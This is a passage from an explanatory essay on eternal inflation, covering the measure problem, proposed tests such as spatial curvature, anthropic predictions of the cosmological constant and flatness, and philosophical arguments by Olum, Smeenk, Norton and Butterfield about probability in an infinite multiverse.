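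Some physicists who favour inflation have conceded the general point. Tegmark (2012), in *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem*, wrote that until someone solves the measure problem, inflation "strictly speaking cannot make any testable predictions at all" and so fails to be scientific in the sense of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Tegmark's example is the strength of the density variations. Even a simple potential with one valley generally gives different strengths depending on whether the field rolled in from the left or the right. The model therefore predicts a spread of values, and there is no agreed way to calculate their odds. Baumann likewise warns that the choice of measure can significantly affect how likely flatness and scale-invariant variations are.

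### Ordinary probabilities in an infinite space

The qualifier "strictly speaking" in Tegmark's sentence matters because some predictions hold under every measure that anyone has seriously tried on them. Tegmark compared two measures in *What does inflation really predict?* (2005) and found that, under both, most galaxies are in regions that inflated enough to explain the uniformity of the sky. Vilenkin wrote in *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) that predictions for the microwave background are "not very sensitive to the choice of measure", although the theory remains incomplete without one.

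The flatness of space is another example. Guth and colleagues cite estimates that galaxies can form only if the last stage of inflation lasts at least 59.5 e-folds, and that about 62 are enough to make space as flat as we observe. They also cite models in which longer periods of inflation become rarer only gradually. In such models, most regions that inflate long enough for galaxies to form also reach about 62 e-folds, so their inhabitants should see a flat universe.

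The defenders can also appeal to their requirement that an acceptable measure leave ordinary probabilities roughly unchanged. The critics can call this circular, since it assumes that the multiverse does not affect local physics. But dropping that assumption would undermine much more than inflation. In an eternally inflating universe, every laboratory experiment also takes place infinitely many times, with every possible result. If that were enough to prevent a test, no experiment could test the Standard Model either. The same situation arises without inflation, because any infinite space whose contents vary at random from place to place contains every local outcome infinitely often. Cosmologists used models with infinite space long before inflation was proposed, and they did not decide that their observations were worthless.

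The comparison with ordinary infinite space does not extend to how we count outcomes. If space is roughly the same everywhere, we can count outcomes inside a large sphere and let the sphere grow. The region near its surface becomes a negligible share of the whole, so the fractions settle down and do not depend on where we put the centre. In eternal inflation, exponential growth keeps most pockets close to the cutoff, so the fractions depend on how we draw it and do not give unique odds. Defenders fill this gap by assuming that local quantum chances are also the right odds for us. This assumption is reasonable, and all of physics makes it, but nobody has derived it from inflation. When Planck's data agree with a model, they support the model and this assumption together.

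### What could count against eternal inflation

In 2012, Guth and Nomura argued that a measurement of positive spatial curvature would count against the multiverse, which also contradicts the critics' claim that no observation could. Space with positive curvature closes on itself like the surface of a sphere, while space with negative curvature is shaped more like a saddle. If our pocket formed when the field tunnelled out of an earlier state, it began with negative curvature. If it came from quantum jumps high on a slope or plateau, so much inflation followed that any curvature would now be too small to detect. Neither route readily produces measurable positive curvature. Guth and Nomura concluded that positive curvature above about one part in 10,000 of the critical density would exclude, with high significance, the eternally inflating multiverse as physicists currently understand it.

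*The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (Wolf and Duerr 2023) quotes a curvature figure from Planck of 0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is consistent with zero. The uncertainty is about 20 times larger than Guth and Nomura's threshold, so the test needs much more precise measurements. Finding the wrong curvature would not absolutely disprove eternal inflation, because a rare pocket might have that curvature by chance, and a defender would need a measure to say how rare. Such a finding would also leave open the possibility that inflation happened and then ended everywhere.

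A net density of some exactly conserved quantity, such as electric charge, would be even more damaging. Sixty e-folds increase the volume of space by a factor of about 10^78 and dilute any such quantity by the same factor. The inflaton's decay cannot replace it, because the decay products must contain a net amount of zero. Astronomers have found no significant net charge in the universe as a whole. If they did, inflation of any kind would be very hard to believe, and endless inflation would be the hardest. Matter outnumbers antimatter, but most physicists think processes in the early universe could have created that imbalance after inflation.

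### How outside assessments judge the theory

Chowdhury and colleagues reviewed nine kinds of criticism and concluded that Planck's data have strengthened the case for inflation, although important questions remain open. They considered only single-field models and commented only briefly on the multiverse, so their conclusion carries more weight on starting conditions and the choice of potential than on the multimess objection.

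Philosophers have tried to separate the questions that the two camps conflate. Wolf and Duerr distinguish reasons to accept a theory from reasons to work on it. They argue that inflation deserves the effort cosmologists put into it because it explains and unifies a great deal and made novel predictions, but they describe the strength of the evidence for it as still contentious. In *Testability and Viability*, Dawid and McCoy find that the defence of inflation's scientific status succeeds if interpreted narrowly, but that the critics have still identified "a significant epistemic issue".

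## What the dispute means for anthropic reasoning

Observers can find themselves only where conditions allow observers. Nobody disputes this, and it explains why we live on a planet and not in the nearly empty space that makes up most of the universe. In a multiverse where some quantity differs from one pocket universe to the next, physicists also hope to use this principle to calculate which value an observer should expect to measure.

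Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability crisis in early universe cosmology*, writes the calculation as P(α) = N(α) × P_i(α), where α is the quantity being predicted. P_i(α) is how common each value of α is among the pockets, according to the measure. N(α) is the density of observers where α has that value, which we have to estimate. To read the product as the chance that we will see α, we also have to assume typicality, meaning that we should reason as if we were a random pick from all those observers. If the critics of inflation are right that no measure has any justification, P_i is undefined and there is no prediction.

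### Weinberg and the cosmological constant

The best-known success of this method is Steven Weinberg's argument about the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. Estimates from quantum field theory are about 120 orders of magnitude larger than the value astronomers observe. In 1987, when most physicists assumed that some unknown principle made the constant exactly zero, Weinberg asked which values would allow life to arise.

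Matter thins out as space expands, but the energy of empty space does not. If the constant is positive, it eventually dominates and stops gravity from gathering matter into new clumps. If this happens too early, galaxies never form. Once a galaxy exists, the constant has no effect on what happens inside it, so Weinberg could use galaxy formation as a stand-in for life. The constant must not greatly exceed the density of matter when most galaxies formed. Distances were then about a sixth of what they are now, so the limit is about 200 times today's matter density. A large negative constant is also ruled out, because the universe would collapse before anyone evolved.

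The limit on the cosmological constant doesn't require a measure. It follows from ordinary gravitational physics and would hold even if ours were the only universe. But it allows values up to 200 times the matter density, and the observed value is only about twice the matter density. To say which values are likely within the limit, physicists need P_i. They usually take it to be flat because the constant could vary over a vastly wider range than the one that permits galaxies, and almost any smooth curve looks flat over a small enough interval.

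If every value of the cosmological constant up to the limit came with equally many observers, the chance of a value as small as ours would be about 1 percent. But pockets with larger values contain fewer galaxies, and when physicists include this, the chance rises to 5 or 12 percent, depending on other cosmological assumptions. Five percent is not impressive on its own, but observations could have counted heavily against the prediction. A constant a thousand times smaller would have had a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 under the same calculation, and physicists who expected zero would have felt vindicated. In 1998, astronomers instead found that the expansion is accelerating, which pointed to a larger constant.

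The assumption of a flat distribution is the argument's weak point because it depends on the measure. Two pockets with nearly the same cosmological constant may differ in everything else, and eternal inflation may produce one kind far more often than the other. The distribution could then be jagged even over a narrow range. Smeenk adds that the argument varies only the cosmological constant. If the early density variations were also stronger, galaxies could form despite a larger constant, so the upper limit on the constant would be higher.

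Physicists still have to choose a measure rather than derive one from theory. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026) uses anthropic reasoning to estimate how much dark matter an observer should expect if dark matter consists of axions, a hypothetical kind of light particle. Since eternal inflation produces an infinite amount of ordinary matter, the calculation counts only the matter inside one causal patch, roughly the region with which a single observer could ever exchange signals. This makes the total finite, but it is one of several possible measures. Janssen presents the cosmological constant as the puzzle that a multiverse could solve, and the measure problem as a difficulty that comes with that solution.

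### Flatter than life requires

Anthropic selection explains a feature of our universe only to the extent that observers need it. In his 2011 Scientific American article, Steinhardt objected that our universe is much flatter, smoother and more precisely scale-invariant than life requires. If typical pockets can't support life and we live in one of the rare exceptions, he argued, we should expect conditions that are barely good enough for life.

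Guth and colleagues' answer for flatness rests on estimates that galaxies need at least 59.5 e-folds of inflation and the observed flatness about 62. They suppose that our pocket formed by tunnelling, so it began empty and strongly curved, and then inflated further. Curvature hinders galaxy growth, much as a large cosmological constant does, and after only 59.5 e-folds it is still about as important as matter. Another 2.5 e-folds reduce it by a factor of e^5, or about 150, to below 1 percent of the critical density, the limit they took from observation.

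The question is how many of the pockets that reach 59.5 e-folds stop before 62. Guth and colleagues cite arguments that the probability density for N e-folds falls as N^(−p), where p is a number of order one. If p is greater than 1, the chance of getting at least N e-folds is proportional to N^(−(p−1)). The chance of reaching 62, given that a pocket has reached 59.5, is then

(59.5/62)^(p−1),

which is 0.96 for p = 2 and 0.88 for p = 4. (If p is 1 or less, the total is infinite unless something limits N, but with a high limit the chance is again close to 1.) A stricter standard of flatness hardly changes this. To bring curvature down to 0.2 percent, about the uncertainty of the later Planck figure, a pocket needs roughly 62.6 e-folds, and the chances become 0.95 and 0.86.

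The answer works because curvature falls exponentially as inflation lasts longer, while longer inflation becomes only gradually rarer. A pocket that inflates 4 percent longer than the minimum is 150 times flatter than necessary. Anthropic selection without inflation would leave us with curvature close to the maximum compatible with galaxies. Steinhardt's complaint about flatness is therefore a good objection to selection alone, but not to selection combined with inflation.

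The calculation assumes that the measure does not raise or lower a pocket's weight for extra inflation. If each additional e-fold multiplied the weight by e³, flatness would be even more certain, but this factor would overwhelm the gentle N^(−p) curve, and we should expect to live wherever inflation lasted longest. That would bring back the critics' unlikeliness problem. If each additional e-fold instead divided the weight by e³, the chance of reaching 62 e-folds would fall to about 1 in 1,800, and Steinhardt would be right. The scale-factor cutoff introduces neither factor, which is one reason the defenders need it or something like it. They also need the N^(−p) curve, which comes from simple assumptions about which potentials are common, not from any established theory.

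Their answer doesn't cover the strength of the density variations. Steinhardt noted that a parameter in the potential typically has to be near 10^(−15) to give variations as weak as those we observe, and that larger values would have produced more stars and galaxies. Very crowded galaxies might be bad places for planets, but showing that would require a separate calculation with its own estimate of the number of observers.

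### Can any measure be coherent?

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, raises a more basic problem. He proposes that a sensible measure should satisfy two conditions. If time passes and you learn nothing, your probabilities should stay the same. And if observers in indistinguishable situations meet, they should agree on the chance of anything they can all observe. Olum then describes an infinite universe in which no measure can satisfy both conditions.

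A machine makes three people every hour, forever. One has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but nobody has looked. The three wake up in separate bedrooms of one apartment, each with a clock that starts at 12:00, and they can meet in the living room to talk. They know how the machine works but not in which hour it made them. The machine produces infinitely many blue cards and infinitely many red ones, so they can't find the odds by counting. But they know that exactly one of the three has a blue card and that nothing else tells them apart, so each must put the chance of having it at 1/3.

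The machine now closes the doors and rearranges the bedrooms into pairs. The two people with red cards from hour 1 are matched with the people with blue cards from hours 1 and 2, the two with red cards from hour 2 with the people with blue cards from hours 3 and 4, and so on. The supply of blue cards never runs out, so everyone gets a partner and every pair has exactly one blue card. Many people with red cards must wait for a partner who doesn't exist yet, so the machine slows time in their rooms. When the doors open, everyone's clock reads 12:30. The two people in each pair talk, and by the same reasoning as before, each must put the chance of having the blue card at 1/2.

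Nobody has learned anything, because everyone knew about the rearrangement from the start. No lives began or ended in between. Olum's first condition therefore keeps the chance at 1/3, while the second requires 1/2. This works like reordering the whole numbers, except that the reordering happens within people's lives. Olum also gives a version in which the number of new people doubles every hour, as in an inflating universe, instead of staying constant, and the contradiction remains.

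A cutoff in time produces this shift. Suppose we stop counting just before the machine's eleventh batch. By then it has made 30 people, ten of them with blue cards, so at 12:00 the chance of blue is 1/3. Only 20 of the 30 get a partner before the cutoff, and ten of those 20 have blue cards, so at 12:30 the chance is 1/2.

Alan Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin accept the shift and give up the first condition, allowing probabilities to change merely because time has passed. Olum illustrates the consequence with an example. You are outside a house with two doors, and you know that exactly one is unlocked. Because of your place in a contrived multiverse, your measure now gives a 99 percent chance that it is the front door. You also know that in ten seconds it will give 99 percent to the back door, although nobody will touch either lock. A tiger appears, and each door is a ten-second run away. On Guth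 and Vanchurin's view, you should run to the back door because you will expect it to be unlocked when you get there, even though you are now almost sure that it is locked.

Their rule is at least consistent, since you always use the probabilities that will apply when the outcome arrives, but your current beliefs no longer guide your current actions. In practice this may hardly matter. Olum's shift from 1/3 to 1/2 in the doubling version requires the machine to delay some people for as long as the population takes to double. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the number of pockets doubles about every 0.23 e-folds, which at today's expansion rate takes more than three billion years, so nobody will notice their probabilities changing over a lifetime. Olum's objection of principle is a good one, but it does not make the scale-factor cutoff useless for ordinary predictions.

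Raphael Bousso, Ben Freivogel and colleagues, by contrast, treat the cutoff as a real end of time. In the example, the universe stops just before the eleventh batch, and ten people with red cards never reach 12:30. Anyone whose door opens has therefore learned that they survived. Everyone with a blue card survives but only half of those with red cards do, so the chance of having a blue card correctly rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and both of Olum's conditions hold.

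This solution turns a mathematical device into a physical catastrophe, with no independent evidence that anything of the kind will happen. It also makes the universe finite, so we can simply count and don't need a measure. Olum remarks that one could just as well conclude that inflation isn't eternal, or that the universe is a simulation on a very large but finite computer.

Some measures avoid the contradiction because they never place a cutoff partway through an observer's life. They assign a probability to each pocket and then pick an observer from the pocket's whole history. But these measures predict too many Boltzmann brains, which are observers that random fluctuations assemble in empty space, complete with false memories. Boltzmann brains are extremely rare, but a pocket like ours has an endless, nearly empty future, so it will eventually contain infinitely many of them for every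 ordinary observer. A measure that makes us almost certainly Boltzmann brains can't be right, because we would then have no reason to trust the observations on which cosmology rests. Olum adds that measures of this kind tend to predict density variations that are far too strong or far too weak.

Olum doesn't conclude that the universe must be finite, since our failure to define probabilities in an infinite universe isn't evidence against living in one. But his argument suggests that the measure problem is worse than having to choose among several good candidate measures.

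### Would a measure be enough?

Smeenk borrows the phrase "predictability crisis" from Vanchurin, Vilenkin and Winitzki (2000) and argues that the crisis would continue even if everyone agreed on a measure. A measure gives the share of pockets that have some property. It doesn't follow that we are a random pick from those pockets, since no process picked us. Anyone who says we should reason as if we were a random pick has to explain why, and from which group.

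The verdict on a theory can depend on which pockets we count. Suppose, for illustration, that one pocket in a million has a cosmological constant in the range we measure, and that one in 100,000 has galaxies. If we count every pocket, the probability of our measurement is one in a million. If we count only pockets with galaxies, it is one in ten. If life doesn't need galaxies and arises in one pocket in 10,000, counting only pockets with life makes it one in a hundred. The evidence for or against the theory therefore depends on guesses about life under conditions nobody has observed.

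Typicality also has strange consequences outside cosmology. Applied to our place in human history, it leads to the doomsday argument that the human population must soon stop growing as it has, since otherwise we would be unusually early. One proposed remedy is to give theories extra initial probability in proportion to the number of observers they predict. This cancels the doomsday conclusion, but it would favor a theory with 10^20 times as many observers as its rival so heavily that evidence could hardly ever outweigh the difference.

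Smeenk's other main argument is that anthropic predictions provide little evidence even when they succeed. In 1987 Weinberg listed four kinds of multiverse that would work for his argument about the cosmological constant, so a successful prediction can't favour eternal inflation over the other three. Physicists like anthropic predictions that don't depend on the details of a theory or its measure, but for the same reason we can't use them to learn those details. Smeenk calls them a compatibility check. This seems right about eternal inflation in particular, though Weinberg's argument did give some support to the general idea that the constant varies.

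Smeenk also argues that anthropic reasoning could weaken the case for inflation itself. Some defenders say it doesn't matter if inflation rarely starts, because observers will exist only where it did. But someone who rejects inflation can make the same argument. An infinite universe with an ordinary big bang would contain some smooth, flat regions by chance, and observers would live in those. The flatness calculation is a partial reply, because selection alone does not explain why space is so much flatter than galaxies require. But the calculation needs a measure, so it doesn't answer anyone who thinks no measure is legitimate.

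### Reasoning without probabilities

If no measure is legitimate, we can still fall back on the weaker logic that Norton proposes. It starts from the fact that we have no reason to think we are in one pocket rather than another. Equal probabilities can't express this when there are infinitely many pockets, because they would add up to zero or infinity rather than 1.

Norton keeps the assumption that we are indifferent about which pocket is ours, but doesn't use probabilities to represent it. If we number the pockets in any order and are indifferent between them, shuffling the numbers should make no difference. Two groups of pockets therefore have the same chance of containing ours whenever some reshuffle turns one group into the other, so all finite groups of the same size have the same chance. Norton ranks every finite group as unlikely, and every group that omits only finitely many pockets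 as likely. Groups that contain infinitely many pockets and also omit infinitely many all have the same chance, which Norton calls "as likely as not".

This logic is very odd. The pockets whose density is within 10 percent of the critical value all belong to the group within 20 percent, but the two groups have exactly the same chance if each includes and omits infinitely many pockets.

Some predictions are still possible. If only finitely many pockets had some special property, we could expect ours to lack it. The logic can also compare certain outcomes of repeated draws. In 1,000 fair lotteries, each with infinitely many tickets, the winning numbers are more likely to be all the same than all below a trillion, because infinitely many combinations fit the first description and only finitely many fit the second.

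The logic of an infinite lottery cannot predict frequencies. If we toss 1,000 coins, we expect about 500 heads, but if we run 1,000 fair lotteries over all the natural numbers and count the even winners, every total from 0 to 1,000 has the same chance. Even if someone could inspect 1,000 pocket universes chosen in this way and count how many resembled ours, the count would not help us predict whether the next one would.

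The argument has a gap that defenders can use, because the shuffle ignores everything about the pockets except their number. Real pockets also have sizes, neighbours and histories, and the defenders hope that some of these facts will single out a measure. Nobody has found such a fact so far, but if one turned up, Norton would have to go back to probabilities, because he holds that physical facts determine which kind of reasoning applies.

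Butterfield (2026), in *The Multiverse*, is more hopeful about testing. He favours a proposal by the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki to test three assumptions as a package: a cosmological theory with its measure, a description of our situation as observers, and a hypothesis about how typical we are. Each package gives a probability for what we observe. We then use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, to work out how much to raise or lower our confidence in the package. Evidence can therefore count against the hypothesis about typicality as well as the cosmological theory.

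The scheme is an improvement because it makes everyone state their assumptions, and it doesn't force us to treat ourselves as typical. But it takes the measure as given, and physicists have mostly tried it on toy models with finitely many pockets, where the measure problem does not arise. Butterfield also points out that we can observe only one pocket, and compares this to estimating the average height of 10,000 people after measuring one. His verdict on the cosmological multiverse is "a definite Maybe". He finds it easier to believe in than the many worlds of quantum theory, but admits that this preference rests more on instinct than on better evidence.
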